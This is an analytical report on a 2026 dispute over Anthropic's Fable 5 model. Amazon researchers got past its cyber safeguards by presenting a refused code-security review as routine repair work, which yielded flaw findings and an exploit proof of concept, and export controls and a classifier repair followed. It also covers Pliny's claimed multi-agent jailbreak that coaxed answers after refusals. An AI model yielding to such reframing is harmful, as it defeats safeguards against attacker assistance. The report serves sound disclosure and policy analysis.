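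Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for an approved list of organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list had over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 had fewer guardrails, but the government could approve each of its users, whereas a public release of Fable 5 had to rely on guardrails.

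Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, a little under three weeks after it went offline. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), his letter cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases models, and to disclose malicious use of either model. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls. On 17 July S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, had told a House committee that the decision did not go through an interagency review and did not need one.

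### What each side says the bypass showed

The most detailed public description comes from Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty pioneer who co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic sent her the research and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says she appears to be the only outside expert who has read it. The researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs.

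Moussouris is surely right that defenders need exactly this help, but she concludes from this that there was no bypass. Fable 5 refused one version of the job and then did much of it when it was described differently, which makes this a bypass, though possibly a harmless one.

On 12 June Anthropic said it had seen the technique identify a small number of minor, previously known flaws, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had given the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. Anthropic called the bypass a borderline case that unlocked only routine defensive work.

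That exploit code may have been the main concern. People familiar with Amazon's worries said they centred on Fable 5 writing "proofs of concept", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. A proof of concept is a short program that demonstrates a flaw by exploiting it. Defenders use one to check a repair, since it should stop working once the flaw is fixed, but an attacker may be able to build on it. In its July list of what the classifiers should block, Anthropic classes exploit development as high-risk and the repair of simple or known flaws as benign. Amazon's researchers seem to have started with a benign request and got a result close to high-risk.

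The administration described a much larger failure. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, wrote on X that a "highly credible trusted partner" had got past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks argued that a bypass letting people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* even says that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities. Moussouris's description doesn't support that, and on 12 June Anthropic believed the government had received only one potential bypass.

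Anthropic and the administration disagreed largely because they were judging different things. Anthropic tested whether the answers in the report were dangerous, and its comparison is good evidence that they weren't. The administration was worried about what else the technique might unlock. Testing a model on known and planted flaws is sensible because researchers can check its answers, but weaker models may find the same flaws easily. A better test of the administration's fear would use the same technique on code whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the reported technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

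Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter against the controls, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. They argued that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi could reproduce the reported behaviour, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The signatories know a great deal about what such models can do, but the letter is weak evidence about the bypass itself because Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't yet read the research.

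Moussouris's reading is therefore the closest thing to an independent technical assessment of Amazon's findings. Anthropic chose her, which calls for some caution, but she said she was not being paid (The Atlantic, quoted in Willison 2026). An administration source dismissed her as a "radical Democrat", but that has no bearing on whether she described the test accurately. When CNAS reviewed the case on 26 June, it said the exact severity "remains contested". A second reader independent of both sides could have settled at least the factual questions.

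### The repair and its price

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, it says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The company worked on the fix with the government and reviewed the evidence with Amazon and others. It also admitted that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

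Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration, according to Anthropic's own tests. So if the technique unlocked nothing beyond what Amazon reported, the repair withholds almost nothing from an attacker and inconveniences programmers. The case for the repair therefore depends on the test with difficult flaws. If Fable 5 would have found harder flaws in response to the same request, the repair is much more worthwhile, because Opus 4.8 presumably couldn't find them.

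Moussouris predicted in June that any repair would weaken the model for defenders, and in July she wrote that it had. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that the organisations most in need of help will never qualify for Mythos 5 and must now use a weaker model for some of their work. Her evidence for the extra blocking is mainly Anthropic's own admission. Neither she nor Anthropic gives a figure, so it is hard to say how much programmers lost. The August update that reduced over-blocking applied to biology, not coding.

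Several important claims about the repair come only from Anthropic:

- **The 99% figure.** Anthropic didn't say how many attempts it made or whether it included variants that the classifier hadn't seen.
- **The harmless remainder.** Anthropic judged for itself that the answers still getting through were too vague to help an attacker.
- **The government's test.** Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". It gives no results, and that phrase doesn't reveal whether the new safeguards did better than the old ones.
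- **The rise in false positives.** This is the easiest of the four to believe, because Anthropic had no reason to invent it.

The comparison with weaker models has a little more outside support. Moussouris, who had read the research, also wrote that other frontier models would find the same bugs, but she didn't describe a test of her own.

### Pliny's separate claims

In the same week, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5 by a different route, using several AI agents to write prompts. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with the model's alleged system prompt.

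Anthropic denied that this bypassed its safety systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which works on nearly all language models, but had not disabled the separate classifiers that guard against the worst dangers. It also said some of the answers didn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got truly dangerous content past the safeguards.

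Most of Anthropic's account is plausible, since a user could easily mistake an answer from Opus 4.8 for one from Fable 5. But Anthropic defined a bypass narrowly, counting only those that give meaningful help with something very dangerous. By Anthropic's own account, Pliny overcame the model's refusals, so one layer of safeguards failed. Request identifiers for the screenshots would let Anthropic show a third party which model wrote each answer.

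It is unclear whether Pliny's posts influenced the government. CyberScoop reports that officials were alarmed by claims from Amazon and "another cybersecurity researcher", whom it doesn't name. The other accounts of the directive concern Amazon and the companies that called after it.

### The case, task by task

| Task | What happened | What isn't publicly clear | What an agreed procedure would have changed |
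|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | Amazon told Anthropic, then senior officials. Other companies also called officials. | The exact date Amazon told Anthropic; whether officials had requested the test; what the other companies reported | Amazon, Anthropic and a technical agency would have shared one case file from the first day. |
| Evidence | Anthropic reviewed a written report, but says the government gave it only verbal evidence. | Whether officials had evidence beyond Amazon's report | Both sides would have had the same documents before any deadline began. |
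| Reproduction | Anthropic gave the reported tasks to weaker models. | The bypass's reproduction rate; whether any agency reproduced it before the directive | CAISI would have tried the technique on easy and difficult flaws. |
| Grading | Anthropic called the bypass narrow, and the administration called it serious. | How the administration reached its view | Each side would have graded it in writing on the same scale, with reasons. |
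| Repair | Anthropic trained a new classifier. | When the classifier was ready; which temporary measures either side considered | The grade would have set the deadline and the temporary measures. |
| Retest | Anthropic and CAISI tested the new safeguards. | The number of attempts and variants; whether Amazon's researchers tried again | The testers would have published success rates and false positives. |
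| Publication | Anthropic described the technique in general terms on 12 June, and Moussouris gave more detail within days. | Most of what Amazon's report contains | Amazon and Anthropic would have issued a joint notice on an agreed date. |

Amazon was right to start by telling the vendor. Also telling the government was defensible, since coordinated disclosure doesn't forbid a finder from warning the authorities. But the warning went to a cabinet secretary before anyone had agreed on how serious the bypass was. Amazon and Anthropic had both signed the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, but it isn't known whether they used it.

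The ninety-minute deadline was too short to train, test and deploy a new classifier, but Anthropic had options between refusing and switching the models off. For example, it could have set a much lower blocking threshold for code-related requests until the new classifier was ready. An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the directive would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". This suggests a temporary measure might have been enough, although the source was defending the government's decision after the fact.

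A common scale would have helped, but it wouldn't have settled the dispute. Anthropic would probably have scored the capability gain as zero on its July scale and graded the bypass CJS-0. Officials could have answered that nobody had yet looked for harder flaws. The two sides would then have been disagreeing about something CAISI could test, rather than about whether Anthropic took the matter seriously.

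Even a good procedure might not have prevented the directive. The NSA wanted export controls before the bypass existed, and officials may have feared that an adversary was already involved, according to Semafor's sources. Other outlets relay the claim about an adversary differently. Fortune says a China-linked group may have used Amazon's bypass, while Tom's Hardware says the group may have gained access to Mythos. Repairing Fable 5's classifier would address only the bypass. Anthropic said the White House didn't mention Chinese access to Mythos when they discussed the bypass.

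If officials did have evidence of an attack, they were right to hurry rather than spend a week on careful grading. They should also have told Anthropic what they suspected. The company keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate bypasses, so three days after the launch it still had almost everything anyone had asked the model. It could have searched those records for the technique that afternoon.
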